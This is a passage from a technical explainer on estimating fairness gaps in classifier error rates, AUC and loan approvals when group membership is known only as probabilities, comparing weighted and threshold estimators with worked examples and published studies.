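| Overall error rate | 1 | everyone | 1[Y ≠ Ŷ] | wrong prediction |

People whom the model wrongly flagged count in the denominators of both the false positive rate and the positive predictive value. They count in the numerator of only the false positive rate, because h₂ selects flagged people for that rate and people with a positive outcome for the predictive value.

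Elzayn and colleagues write the same estimator with an event in place of h₁ and a function f in place of h₂. Their f can take values other than 0 and 1. If the model outputs a risk score, f could be the number of points by which the score overstates each person's risk, and the estimator would give each group's average overstatement.

An auditor who wants several measures can build a weighted confusion matrix for each group, in which each cell holds the sum of its members' probabilities of belonging to that group. In the running example, which covers only people with negative outcomes, group 1 has 130 false positives (FP) and 870 true negatives, and group 0 has 70 and 930. If the auditor also had the true positives (TP) and false negatives (FN), they could calculate any measure that depends only on the four counts, including some that don't fit the general form, such as the F1 score, 2TP ÷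 (2TP + FP + FN).

Standard software can do the arithmetic. *Advanced Usage of MetricFrame*, from the documentation for Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit for comparing models across groups, explains how to supply a weight for each person. The toolkit also requires a group label, so the auditor can list everyone twice, once in group 1 with weight p and once in group 0 with weight 1 − p. The running example then has 4,000 rows and gives the same 13% and 7%. A margin of error that treats those rows as 4,000 different people would be wrong.

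### The denominator trap

The formula that Badrinarayanan and colleagues present as the standard false positive rate actually gives the share of all group members whom the model wrongly flags. That share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of members whose true outcome is negative. Osoba and colleagues repeat the formula in 2026, both for known groups and in its weighted form.

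| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True outcome negative | 900 | 600 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 90 ÷ 900 = 10% | 60 ÷ 600 = 10% |
| Share of all members wrongly flagged | 90 ÷ 1,000 = 9% | 60 ÷ 1,000 = 6% |

An auditor who read the last row as false positive rates would report a 3-point gap where there is none. The formula can also hide a gap. If the model wrongly flagged 90 people in group 0 instead of 60, that group's false positive rate would be 15%, against 10% in group 1, but the formula would give 9% for both.

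The mistake probably comes from extending an estimator that Chen and colleagues designed for approval rates, where every applicant belongs in the denominator. LinkedIn's version replaces the approval decision with a function f(Y, Ŷ) but still sums over everyone in the denominator. In the notation of Wastvedt and colleagues, it fixes h₁ at 1. This works for the selection rate and the overall error rate, but not for the false positive rate, because people with positive outcomes add zero to the numerator and still count in the denominator. Removing them from the data before calculating anything fixes the problem. Osoba and colleagues do this in an appendix, where they need false positive rates for another measure, so the paper contains both versions.

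LinkedIn uses the formula to test whether the burden of false flags falls equally on different groups, a test it calls Equal Revocation of Opportunity. The share of all members who are wrongly flagged is a reasonable measure of that burden, but it is not the false positive rate.

Both LinkedIn papers report figures for a hypothetical model of 0.00121 for white members and 0.00126 for Black members. If the actual outcome was negative for 95% of the white members and 99% of the Black members, the false positive rate would be about 0.00127 for both groups. The papers do not report those shares, so a reader cannot tell whether the two rates differ.

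### LinkedIn's three estimators

Both papers distinguish three calculations that use membership probabilities. They call all three "disparity estimators", but only one measures how well a model performs.

The model performance estimator is the formula just discussed:

μ(a) = Σᵢ pᵢ(a) · f(Yᵢ, Ŷᵢ) ÷ Σᵢ pᵢ(a)

The output metric estimator replaces the comparison of outcome and prediction with a single fact about each person:

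μ(a) = Σᵢ pᵢ(a) · Yᵢ ÷ Σᵢ pᵢ(a)

Here Y need not be something a model tried to predict. In LinkedIn's example, Y is whether a member holds a senior role. In a random sample of US members, the estimated share in senior roles was 23.3% for white members and 21.9% for Black members. A separate LinkedIn analysis, limited to members who had stated their race, found shares of 34.6% and 33.4%. The order is the same, but both shares are more than 11 points higher, and Osoba and colleagues attribute the difference in levels to differences between the two populations. A gap in seniority reflects people's careers or who joins LinkedIn, and is not evidence that any of the company's models makes more mistakes for one group.

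The probabilistic count estimator concerns the make-up of a pool of people, such as a list of candidates. It gives the probability that the pool contains at least one member of group a:

P(at least one) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − pᵢ(a))

The symbol Π means that the terms are multiplied together. Each term is the chance that one person is not in the group, so the product is the chance that nobody is. In a pool of ten people who each have a probability of 0.2, the chance of at least one member is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. That is just below the 90% that LinkedIn gives as an example standard, even though the expected number of members is two. For a minimum of two members, the auditor has to add up the chances of every combination that falls short, using the Poisson binomial distribution. With these ten people, the chance of at least two is 62%.

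This estimator uses neither true outcomes nor predictions, and an auditor could not compare its result with an error rate. Unlike the other two, it also assumes that one person's membership carries no information about another's once their names and addresses are known. If the ten people were all from one family, the chance that at least one of them belonged to the group would be closer to 20% than to 89%.

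### More than two groups

With more than two groups, the auditor calculates a weighted rate for each group from that group's probabilities and compares the pairs of interest.

Suppose group 0 in the running example consists of two groups, 2 and 3. In North, the probabilities for groups 1, 2 and 3 are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. In South, they are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

| | Weight among the wrongly flagged | Weight among all negatives | Weighted false positive rate |
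|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 + 120 = 130 | 200 + 800 = 1,000 | 13.0% |
| Group 2 | 10 + 15 = 25 | 200 + 100 = 300 | 8.3% |
| Group 3 | 30 + 15 = 45 | 600 + 100 = 700 | 6.4% |

Group 1's result is still 13%, but it now differs from group 2's by 4.7 points and from group 3's by 6.6 points. The earlier gap of 6 points was between group 1 and everyone else. This distinction is easy to overlook in an audit of several racial groups, where 1 minus the probability of being Black is the probability of belonging to any other group, not the probability of being white.

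Merging groups only requires adding each person's probabilities of belonging to them. For one of its tests, LinkedIn combines Black, Hispanic and Native American members this way and compares the combined group with everyone else. This comparison hides any differences among the three groups.

### Measures that are not simple error rates

The weighted estimator needs no change for a more complicated measure if that measure is still an average of one number per person or per event. LinkedIn scores the quality of a ranked list with normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which is 1 when the most relevant items come first and lower when they do not. Mistakes near the top lower the score most. To compare the service that different groups receive, Osoba and colleagues weight each list's NDCG by the probability that its viewer belongs to the group. If someone with a 0.8 probability of being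 in group 1 gets a list that scores 0.6, and someone with a 0.2 probability gets one that scores 0.9, the weighted average is 0.66 for group 1 and 0.84 for group 0.

LinkedIn has also designed, but not yet deployed, a test of whether the same risk score corresponds to the same average outcome in each group. At each of several reference scores, the test averages the outcomes of people with similar scores, giving more weight to those whose scores are closer. The weighted version multiplies each person's closeness weight by their probability of belonging to the group. If 25% of people in group 1 with a given score default, compared with 35% of people in group 0 with that score, the score overstates group 1's risk relative to group 0's.

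The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is different because it is an average over pairs of people. The previous section used it to describe membership probabilities. Applied to a lender's model, it is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. For the AUC within group a, both members of the pair must belong to the group, so the weight of the pair is the product of two probabilities. With s for the risk score, i for a defaulter and j for a borrower who repaid, the formula in Osoba and colleagues is

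AUC_w(a) = Σ pᵢ(a) · pⱼ(a) · 1[sᵢ > sⱼ] ÷ Σ pᵢ(a) · pⱼ(a)

where the sums run over pairs. Consider four borrowers. J and K defaulted, with scores of 0.9 and 0.5. L and M repaid, with scores of 0.6 and 0.3. The probability of belonging to group 1 is 0.2 for J and M and 0.8 for K and L.

| Pair | Defaulter ranked higher? | Weight for group 1 | Weight for group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| J and L | Yes | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
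| J and M | Yes | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 |
| K and L | No | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
| K and M | Yes | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 |

Each column of weights adds up to 1, so each group's AUC is the total weight of the correctly ranked pairs, which is 0.36 for group 1 and 0.96 for group 0. The model ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so its unweighted AUC is 0.75. The only pair it ranks incorrectly consists of the two people most likely to be in group 1.

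The number of pairs grows quickly, and the lending example, with 400 defaulters and 1,600 borrowers who repaid, already has 640,000. LinkedIn's design therefore includes a version that uses a random sample of pairs, and another that avoids pairs by building each group's ROC curve from weighted true and false positive rates. An auditor can also use scikit-learn's `roc_auc_score` function, which accepts a weight for each person. Running it once per group, with each person's probability of belonging to that group as the weight, gives the within-group AUC.

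Comparing within-group AUCs can miss a serious problem. Suppose that in group 1 all defaulters score 0.9 and all repayers 0.6, while in group 0 they score 0.4 and 0.1. The ranking within each group is perfect, but group 1's repayers score higher than group 0's defaulters. A lender that rejected everyone above 0.5 would turn away all of group 1 and accept all of group 0. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) therefore also defines an inter-group AUC, which compares positive cases from one group with negative cases from another. The definition uses group labels, but membership probabilities can replace them here too. To compare defaulters in group 1 with repayers in group 0, each pair gets the weight pᵢ · (1 − pⱼ), which gives an inter-group AUC of 0.84 for the four borrowers above.

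LinkedIn's Listwise Outcome Test applies the idea to neighbours in a ranked list. It measures how much more relevant a member of group a turned out to be, on average, than a member of group b ranked immediately below. A negative result means the lower-ranked members of group b were more relevant on average, which suggests the ranking puts them too low. When group membership is known only as a probability, each pair is weighted by the chance that the upper person is in a multiplied by the chance that the lower person is in b.

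Multiplying the probabilities requires the same independence assumption as the probabilistic count. That assumption is plausible for two borrowers drawn at random, but Osoba and colleagues point out that a ranking model may place similar candidates next to each other. If two neighbours each have a 0.5 probability of being in group 1 but always belong to the same group, the product gives a 25% chance that the upper one is in group 1 and the lower one in group 0, when the true chance is zero. The size and direction of the error depend on the ranking system, and LinkedIn has not yet measured the error in its own system.

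## When the weighted estimate is wrong

The weighted estimator can miss the true gap even when every membership probability is correct and the auditor has unlimited data. In the running example, it estimates a false positive rate of 13% for group 1 and 7% for group 0, a gap of 6 points. It does this by assigning everyone in a district that district's average rate, 5% in North and 15% in South. If one group has a higher false positive rate than the other within the same district, the true gap changes but the estimate stays at 6 points.

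### Three truths behind one estimate

The table shows three ways the model's mistakes could be divided between the groups. Each entry gives the false positive rate, with the number of people wrongly flagged in brackets.

| | Case 1: neighbours fare alike | Case 2: group 1 fares worse | Case 3: group 1 fares better |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, group 1 (200 people) | 5% (10) | 9% (18) | 3% (6) |
| North, group 0 (800 people) | 5% (40) | 4% (32) | 5.5% (44) |
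| South, group 1 (800 people) | 15% (120) | 17% (136) | 12% (96) |
| South, group 0 (200 people) | 15% (30) | 7% (14) | 27% (54) |
| True rate, group 1 | 13% | 15.4% | 10.2% |
| True rate, group 0 | 7% | 4.6% | 9.8% |
| True gap | 6 points | 10.8 points | 0.4 points |
| Weighted estimate of the gap | 6 points | 6 points | 6 points |

In every case the model wrongly flags 50 people in North and 150 in South. The auditor has only those totals and the probabilities, so the estimated gap is the same in every case. It is right in case 1, where the whole gap arises because group 1 lives mostly in the district with more errors. In case 2 it understates the gap by almost half, and in case 3 it is sizeable although there is hardly any gap.

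A larger town with the same proportions would give the same wrong estimates. Wastvedt and colleagues simulated this problem with samples of 1,000 to 10,000 people and found that larger samples reduced random error but not statistical bias. Kallus and colleagues derived exact limits on how far the true value can be from the estimate.

### The covariance formula

Chen and colleagues worked out the size of the error using the covariance, which measures how much two things tend to occur together. For two yes-or-no facts, it is the share of people for whom both are true, minus the product of the two separate shares. In North in case 2, 18 of the 1,000 people (1.8%) belong to group 1 and have a wrong flag. If membership and wrong flags were unrelated, the figure would be 20% × 5%, or 1%. The covariance is 0.018 − 0.010 = 0.008.

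Let F be 1 for a person whom the model wrongly flags and 0 for anyone else, and count only people whose true outcome is negative. As the data grow, the error in group 1's estimate approaches

FPR_w(1) − FPR(1) = −E[Cov(A, F | Z)] ÷ P(A = 1)

E[…] is the average over everyone counted, and Cov(A, F | Z) is the covariance among people with the same proxy values, here the same district. The error is the negative of the average covariance, divided by the group's share of the people counted. The proof takes four steps.

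1. With unlimited data, the weighted estimate is E[p · F] ÷ E[p]. Because the probabilities are correct, their average E[p] equals the group's true share, P(A = 1).
2. People with the same proxy values all have the same p. Replacing each person's F with the average F in their district therefore leaves the numerator unchanged, and it can be written as E[E(A | Z) · E(F | Z)].
3. The true rate is E[A · F] ÷ P(A = 1). Averaging within each district first turns its numerator into E[E(A · F | Z)].
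4. The denominators match, so the error is E[E(A | Z) · E(F | Z) − E(A · F | Z)] ÷ P(A = 1). The expression inside the outer brackets is the covariance with its sign reversed.

Case 2 confirms the formula:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Share in group 1 with a wrong flag | 18 ÷ 1,000 = 0.018 | 136 ÷ 1,000 = 0.136 |
| Share in group 1 × share with a wrong flag | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010 | 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.120 |
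| Covariance | 0.008 | 0.016 |

The average covariance is 0.012, and group 1 makes up half of the people counted, so the estimate for group 1 should be off by −0.012 ÷ 0.5 = −0.024, or 2.4 percentage points too low. This matches the actual error, since the estimate is 13% and the true rate is 15.4%. For group 0, the covariance has the same size and the opposite sign, so the estimate is 2.4 points too high, at 7% instead of 4.6%. Together, the two errors make the estimated gap between the groups 4.8 points too small.

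Elzayn and colleagues calculate the error in the gap directly. They divide the average covariance by the variance of membership, P(A = 1) · P(A = 0), and reverse the sign. In case 2 this gives −0.012 ÷ 0.25, which is again −4.8 points. They compute the covariance among people with the same probability, whereas Chen and colleagues compute it among people with the same proxy values. If the probabilities are correct, both methods give the same average, so an auditor can treat two neighbourhoods with the same p as one.

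*Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024) omits the minus sign from the theorem, although its discussion of the theorem describes the direction correctly. Using the printed version to correct the estimate in case 2 would lower group 1's rate from 13% to 10.6%, when the true rate is 15.4%.

### What determines the size of the error

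Within a district, the covariance equals p(1 − p) multiplied by d, where d is group 1's error rate minus group 0's in that district. p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.16 when p is 0.2 or 0.8, and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A given difference in error rates between the groups within a district therefore distorts the estimate most where the auditor is least certain who belongs to which group.

In the running example, p(1 − p) is 0.16 in both districts. Dividing by the variance of 0.25 gives 0.64, so

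true gap = 6 points + 0.64 × average difference within districts

In case 2 the differences are 5 and 10 points, which average 7.5, and 0.64 × 7.5 gives the missing 4.8 points. In case 3 they are −2.5 and −15, which average −8.75, and 0.64 × −8.75 is −5.6, so the estimate is 5.6 points too high. If the districts were more segregated, with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95, the multiplier would be only 0.19. An auditor can calculate the multiplier from the probabilities alone, but needs group labels to calculate the differences.

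The weighted estimate is exactly right if both groups have the same error rate within each district, as in case 1, or if every probability is 0 or 1. It can also be right by coincidence. If group 1's error rate were 5 points higher than group 0's in North and 5 points lower in South, the two covariances would cancel and the true gap would be 6 points, matching the estimate. The audit would then report the correct overall gap but would not show that the model disadvantages a different group in each district.

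More informative proxies usually improve the estimate, because they push p towards 0 or 1, but they can also make it worse. An auditor who did not know anyone's district would give everyone a probability of 0.5 and estimate a rate of 10% for both groups. In case 3, the true gap is 0.4 points, so that estimate of no gap is much closer than the 6 points estimated from the districts. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues cite two earlier studies which found that accurate proxies do not necessarily produce accurate estimates of disparity. Xin and colleagues give a similar warning about regressions that use predicted race instead of true race.

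Osoba and colleagues list a related limitation of LinkedIn's audit system. Members whose names and locations reveal little about their race count almost equally towards every group, and the researchers warn that having many such members will pull measured gaps towards zero. This always happens when everyone has the same probabilities, but otherwise it is only a tendency, as case 3 shows.

The weighted estimate can hide gaps for small groups whose membership is hard to predict. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the population and everyone has a probability of about 0.01 of belonging to it. Its weighted error rate will be almost exactly the population average, even if the classifier errs twice as often on its members. BISG is somewhat more informative than this for every group, but Wastvedt and colleagues cite an AUC of only 0.61 for American Indian and Alaska Native people. Finding no gap for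 such a group is therefore only weak evidence that there is none.

LinkedIn's validation could not have detected this kind of error, because the company generated the race probabilities in its test data independently of the outcomes, which makes the covariance zero by design. It created 40,000 synthetic ranked lists with known gaps in relevance between neighbouring candidates, ran its encrypted calculation on them and recovered the gaps to within 0.0003. This shows that encryption had not corrupted the arithmetic, which is what the test was meant to check.

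### Which way the error goes

The direction of the bias depends on which group has the higher error rate among people with the same proxy values. McCartan and colleagues prove that if group 1 has the higher rate at every combination of surname, location and other observed characteristics, the estimated gap will be lower than the true gap. The same result holds under the weaker condition that the covariance between error and membership in group 1, given those characteristics, is positive on average.

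"Lower" here means lower on the number line, which is not always closer to zero. Suppose the groups swap places, so that 80% of group 1 lives in North and 80% of group 0 lives in South. Suppose also that group 1 has the higher error rate in both districts.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| North | 5.5% of 800 people (44) | 3% of 200 people (6) |
| South | 19% of 200 people (38) | 14% of 800 people (112) |
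| True rate | 8.2% | 11.8% |
| Weighted estimate | 7% | 13% |

The true gap is −3.6 points and the estimated gap is −6. The estimate is lower than the truth, as the result requires, but it exaggerates group 1's advantage. McCartan and colleagues say that the weighted estimate understates a disparity, which is true only when the group that fares worse among neighbours also fares worse overall.

Chen and colleagues took about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 for which the applicant's race was known. They estimated racial gaps in approval as if race were unknown, using the racial make-up of each census tract as the probability. The weighted estimator understated the white–Black and white–Hispanic gaps. Most people lived in tracts where lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, which is the condition under which the formula gives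 an underestimate. The estimator understated the gap between white and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants only slightly, and far fewer people lived in tracts where lenders approved white applicants more often than their Asian or Pacific Islander neighbours. The probabilities described each tract's adult residents, not its mortgage applicants, so some of the error may come from incorrect probabilities.

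Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also estimated approval rates from location alone, for 1.46 million applications in five eastern states. The weighted estimates were especially poor for Black and Hispanic applicants. In a test on party registration in North Carolina, McCartan and colleagues found that the weighted estimator understated the gap between Black and white voters by more than half.

The weighted estimate can also err in the opposite direction. In a hypothetical example from Chen and colleagues, a lender approves members of the disadvantaged group more often than their neighbours in both a rich and a poor district.

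| | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | District average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich district | 70% of 70 applicants | 80% of 30 applicants | 73% |
| Poor district | 20% of 30 applicants | 30% of 70 applicants | 27% |

The true approval rates are 55% and 45%, a gap of 10 points. Assigning everyone the district average gives estimates of 59.2% and 40.8%, a gap of 18.4 points.

None of these tests concerns a classifier's mistakes. Black applicants may have lower approval rates than their white neighbours for many reasons, including differences in income that the model measures correctly. Lower approval rates therefore don't show that the model wrongly flags a larger share of the Black applicants who would have repaid. An auditor who wants to call a weighted false positive gap a minimum needs evidence about wrong flags among neighbours, not just approvals.

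### Error rates and probabilities that are themselves wrong

The covariance formula for approval rates assumes that the probabilities are correct. It can be used for the false positive rate only if p is correct among people whose true outcome is negative, which may not be true of BISG probabilities. Wastvedt and colleagues derived a version for error rates that allows for incorrect probabilities.

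For the false positive rate, their formula uses the average probability error (p minus true membership) among the people whom the model wrongly flagged and among those whom it correctly left alone. In case 2 these averages are

| | Wrongly flagged (200 people) | Correctly not flagged (1,800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1's weight | 130 | 870 |
| Group 1's true number | 154 | 846 |
| Difference | −24 | +24 |
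| Average probability error | −24 ÷ 200 = −0.12 | +24 ÷ 1,800 = +0.013 |

In case 2, p is correct for each district as a whole but too low for the people with wrong flags, because they are more likely than others in their district to belong to group 1.

Write m for the group's weighted rate, r for the overall rate, s for the group's true share of the people counted, and e₁ and e₀ for the average errors among the wrongly flagged and the correctly unflagged. Then

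error in the estimate = [(1 − m) · r · e₁ − m · (1 − r) · e₀] ÷ s

For group 1 in case 2, m is 0.13, r is 0.1 and s is 0.5. The numerator is 0.87 × 0.1 × (−0.12) − 0.13 × 0.9 × 0.0133, which is −0.012. Dividing by 0.5 gives −0.024, the same 2.4 points as before.

If the probabilities undercount a group among the wrongly flagged, its estimated rate falls, and overcounting the group among the others lowers the rate further, so errors in opposite directions add up. Errors in the same direction offset each other, and they cancel completely if the probabilities undercount the group by the same proportion in both places, since the numerator and denominator of its rate then shrink by that proportion.

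This is why the probabilities need to be calibrated among the people in the denominator. To take an extreme case, suppose each district also has 1,000 people with a positive outcome, all of them in group 0. Group 1 then makes up 10% of all residents in North and 40% in South, half its shares among people with a negative outcome. An auditor who used these figures for the false positive rate would get

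FPR_w(1) = (0.1 × 50 + 0.4 × 150) ÷ (0.1 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 1,000) = 65 ÷ 500 = 13%

FPR_w(0) = (0.9 × 50 + 0.6 × 150) ÷ (0.9 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 1,000) = 135 ÷ 1,500 = 9%

Halving all of group 1's weights leaves its estimated error rate unchanged. Group 0's weights grow by different proportions in the two districts, which raises its estimated rate from 7% to 9%. In case 1, where both groups have the same error rate within each district and the estimate would otherwise be exact, the estimated gap falls from 6 points to 4.

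The condition is easy to overlook in a real study. Wastvedt and colleagues applied their method to a model that predicts osteoporosis in women on Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. They assumed that BISG's average errors were the same for women with and without the disease, reasoning that osteoporosis should be unrelated to having an unusual name for one's racial group. But a diagnosis, like a default in the lending example, can still be informative about group membership. They also used published osteoporosis rates for each racial group, and the assumption is safe only to the extent that those rates are similar or surname and address account for the differences.

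### Including the model's inputs among the proxies

The bias seems bound to disappear in one situation, when the proxy variables include all of the classifier's inputs. The prediction depends only on those inputs, so everyone with the same proxy values gets the same prediction, and among them it can't covary with group membership. Chen and colleagues make this point about the outputs of machine-learning models. McCartan and colleagues think the weighted estimator is biased in most settings, but they make an exception for audits of algorithms where the probabilities incorporate everything the algorithm uses.

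The argument is correct for selection rates, but error rates also depend on the true outcome, which the inputs do not determine. Suppose a crude lending model uses only the borrower's district, flagging everyone in South and nobody in North.

| | Borrowers | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, group 1 | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| North, group 0 | 800 | 450 | 350 |
| South, group 1 | 800 | 450 | 350 |
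| South, group 0 | 200 | 150 | 50 |

The auditor also knows the district, so the proxies include the model's only input. The probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 are correct for each district's borrowers, but the weighted estimator still gets only one of four measures right.

| Measure | Group 1 | Group 0 | True gap | Weighted estimate of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 80% | 20% | +60 points | +60 points |
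| False positive rate | 75% | 25% | +50 points | +60 points |
| Positive predictive value | 43.75% | 25% | +18.75 points | 0 |
| Overall error rate | 50% | 50% | 0 | +12 points |

The estimated false positive rate is wrong because the probabilities describe all borrowers, while the rate covers only those who repaid. Among repayers, group 1's share is 25% in North and 75% in South. With these shares as the probabilities, the weighted estimator gives the correct false positive rates of 75% and 25%, because all repayers in a district have the same prediction. The defence therefore works for false positive and false negative rates too, but only with probabilities calibrated separately for each true outcome. To calibrate them, the auditor has to know how repayment differs between groups within each district.

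For the other two measures, it is not enough for the group probabilities to be calibrated among the people in the denominator. Every flagged borrower lives in South, and 0.8 is the correct probability for them. But group 1's flagged borrowers default more often than group 0's, and the weighted estimator assigns both groups the district's average of 40%. The estimate of the overall error rate is wrong for the same reason, because within each district, whether the prediction is a mistake depends only on whether the borrower repays.

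Even for selection rates, the defence works only if the probabilities are correct given the model's inputs. A real credit model may use income, debts and payment history, and no census table gives the racial make-up of people with a certain surname, address, income and payment history. A BISG probability takes no account of the model's inputs, even if the auditor has them on file. If group 1's members earn less than neighbours with the same surname, and the model flags people with low incomes, membership and flags will still covary among people with the same BISG probability.

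An auditor can do without the full set of inputs if the probabilities are correct, on average, at each value of the result being measured. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call this property mean consistency. For the false positive rate, the average probability among people wrongly flagged must equal the group's true share of them, and the same must hold among people correctly left alone. Both of Wastvedt and colleagues' average errors are then zero. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues prove that mean consistency makes their own estimator of approval rates unbiased. The estimator combines the average probability at each outcome with the number of people who had that outcome. Ordinary BISG generally lacks mean consistency because it ignores the outcome. They propose treating the outcome as another proxy variable, which means training the probabilities on records that contain both the outcome and the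 person's true group.

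## Assigning each person to the most likely group

Many auditors use the probabilities to assign each person to a single group, then calculate error rates as if the assigned groups were the true ones. McCartan and colleagues think this method, called the threshold estimator, is perhaps the most common way to estimate racial disparities from BISG.

The auditor chooses a cut-off q of at least 0.5. Anyone with p above q goes into group 1, anyone with 1 − p above q goes into group 0, and the auditor leaves everyone else out. The false positive rate for group 1 is then

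FPR_t(1) = Σᵢ 1[pᵢ > q] · 1[Yᵢ = 0] · 1[Ŷᵢ = 1] ÷ Σᵢ 1[pᵢ > q] · 1[Yᵢ = 0]

A variant puts each person in the group with the highest probability and leaves nobody out. With two groups, this is the same as using a cut-off of 0.5, except for ties. With three groups, the results can differ, because someone with probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 is assigned to the first group but would be left out under a cut-off of 0.5.

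In the running example, p is 0.2 in North and 0.8 in South. With any cut-off below 0.8, everyone in South goes into group 1 and everyone in North into group 0. The estimated false positive rates are therefore the district rates, 15% and 5%, and the estimated gap is 10 points. That is too large in case 1, where the true gap is 6 points, and slightly too small in case 2, where it is 10.8 points. In case 3 there is almost no true gap. At a cut-off of 0.8 or more, nobody is assigned to a group, so there is no estimate.

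The method is convenient because once everyone has a label, ordinary software can run the usual significance tests and regressions and produce tables that count whole people. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer write in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) that lenders still widely use both versions in fair-lending work.

Assigning each person to the most likely group discards the information about uncertainty in the probabilities, so someone with a probability of 0.51 counts as much as someone with 0.99. In the example, this puts 400 of the 2,000 people in the wrong group, and the resulting table does not show it. The method also distorts head counts, because it tends to assign uncertain members of small groups to large ones. When Chasalow and colleagues assigned each Florida voter to their most likely race, the estimated white share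 of the electorate was 5.8 percentage points too high and the Black share 2.2 points too low. Averaging the probabilities instead cut the mean error across five racial categories from 2.3 points to 1.0.

### Two sources of error

Earlier studies had found that audits with estimated race exaggerated gaps in lending, but not why. Chen and colleagues traced the error to two kinds of difference: differences between groups within an area, and differences between areas within a group. Their formula has three terms for each group, but it simplifies to two:

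error in group 1's rate = w · (rate of wrongly included − rate of correctly included) + m · (rate of correctly included − rate of missed)

Here w is the share of people assigned to group 1 who belong to group 0, and m is the share of group 1's members whom the auditor did not assign to it. The w term compares different groups in the same areas, and the m term compares members of one group in different areas.

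In case 2, the auditor assigns the residents of South to group 1. Of these residents, 20% belong to group 0 and have a false positive rate of 7%, compared with 17% for those who belong to group 1. Including them lowers the estimate by 0.2 × (17 − 7) = 2 points. The auditor also misses the 20% of group 1 who live in North, where their rate is only 9%. Missing them raises the estimate by 0.2 × (17 − 9) = 1.6 points. The estimate for group 1 is therefore 15%, which is 0.4 points below the correct 15.4%. The same calculation for group 0 gives an estimate 0.4 points too high.

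| Gap, in percentage points | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gap | 6 | 10.8 | 0.4 |
| Error from differences between groups within an area | 0 | −3 | +3.5 |
| Error from differences between areas within a group | +4 | +2.2 | +6.1 |
| Threshold estimate | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Weighted estimate | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The threshold estimate is wrong even in case 1, where neighbours have the same error rates and the weighted estimate is exact. Differences between areas add a second source of error to the threshold estimate that the weighted estimate doesn't have. In case 2, the threshold estimate is closer to the truth than the weighted estimate only because its two errors nearly cancel.

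### Two lending examples

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a lender that serves a rich and a poor neighbourhood. The rich neighbourhood has 70 applicants from the advantaged group and 30 from the disadvantaged group, and the poor one has the reverse. In their first example, the lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. In the second, described in the previous section, the lender approves disadvantaged applicants more often than advantaged applicants from the same neighbourhood.

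| | Lender looks only at neighbourhood | Lender favours disadvantaged applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in rich area, advantaged / disadvantaged | 100% / 100% | 70% / 80% |
| Approval in poor area, advantaged / disadvantaged | 0% / 0% | 20% / 30% |
| True approval rates | 70% / 30% | 55% / 45% |
| True gap | 40 points | 10 points |
| Threshold estimate of the gap | 100 points | 46 points |
| Weighted estimate of the gap | 40 points | 18.4 points |

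With a cut-off of 0.5, the auditor counts all 100 residents of the rich neighbourhood as advantaged and all 100 residents of the poor one as disadvantaged. This puts 60 applicants in the wrong group, 30 disadvantaged people who got loans and 30 advantaged people who did not. The lender who looks only at the neighbourhood therefore seems to approve every advantaged applicant and reject every disadvantaged one.

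Chen and colleagues use the second example to show how differences between neighbours distort the estimate. By their formula, though, those differences account for only 6 of the 36 points of exaggeration. The other 30 come from the contrast between the rich and poor areas, as in the first example.

### The mortgage test

Chen and colleagues tested thresholding with cut-offs of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. They used the same 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 as in their test of the weighted estimator, again with location as the only proxy for race.

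Thresholding estimated the white approval rate accurately but put the Black and Hispanic rates too low. It therefore overstated the white-Black and white-Hispanic gaps, which the weighted estimator had understated. The overstatement grew as the cut-off rose, and the share of people left unclassified increased from 6.5% at a cut-off of 0.5 to 63% at 0.9.

A high cut-off selects an unrepresentative part of each group. Black applicants in heavily Black tracts had lower approval rates than Black applicants elsewhere, and the same was true of Hispanic applicants in heavily Hispanic tracts. These tracts tended to be poorer. With a cut-off of 0.9, the auditor counts only applicants from the most segregated tracts and treats their approval rate as the whole group's.

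A low cut-off of 0.5 gave a smaller error because its wrong assignments offset more of the exaggeration from segregation. A lower cut-off includes more people from other groups. Within the same kinds of tract, lenders approved white applicants more often than Black or Hispanic ones, so white applicants wrongly assigned to the Black group raised its apparent approval rate, while Black applicants wrongly assigned to the white group lowered that group's rate. Both mistakes shrank the estimated gap.

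An auditor without race labels cannot tell how close the two errors come to cancelling, so the result does not justify preferring 0.5 elsewhere. In the same paper's simulation of three neighbourhoods, lowering the cut-off from 0.75 to 0.5 changed neither the assignments nor the error. In the mortgage data, the pattern did not hold for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who lived in more mixed areas. Thresholding could overstate or understate their gap with white applicants.

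### Why assigned race can also hide a gap

Surnames tend to distort the estimate in the opposite direction from addresses. Suppose that, within one area, people of the same race have the same error rate whatever their surname. The members whom a surname-based rule misses then fare no differently from those it finds, so the m term disappears. Chasalow and colleagues show that what remains always shrinks the gap:

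estimated gap = true gap × (1 − w₁ − w₀)

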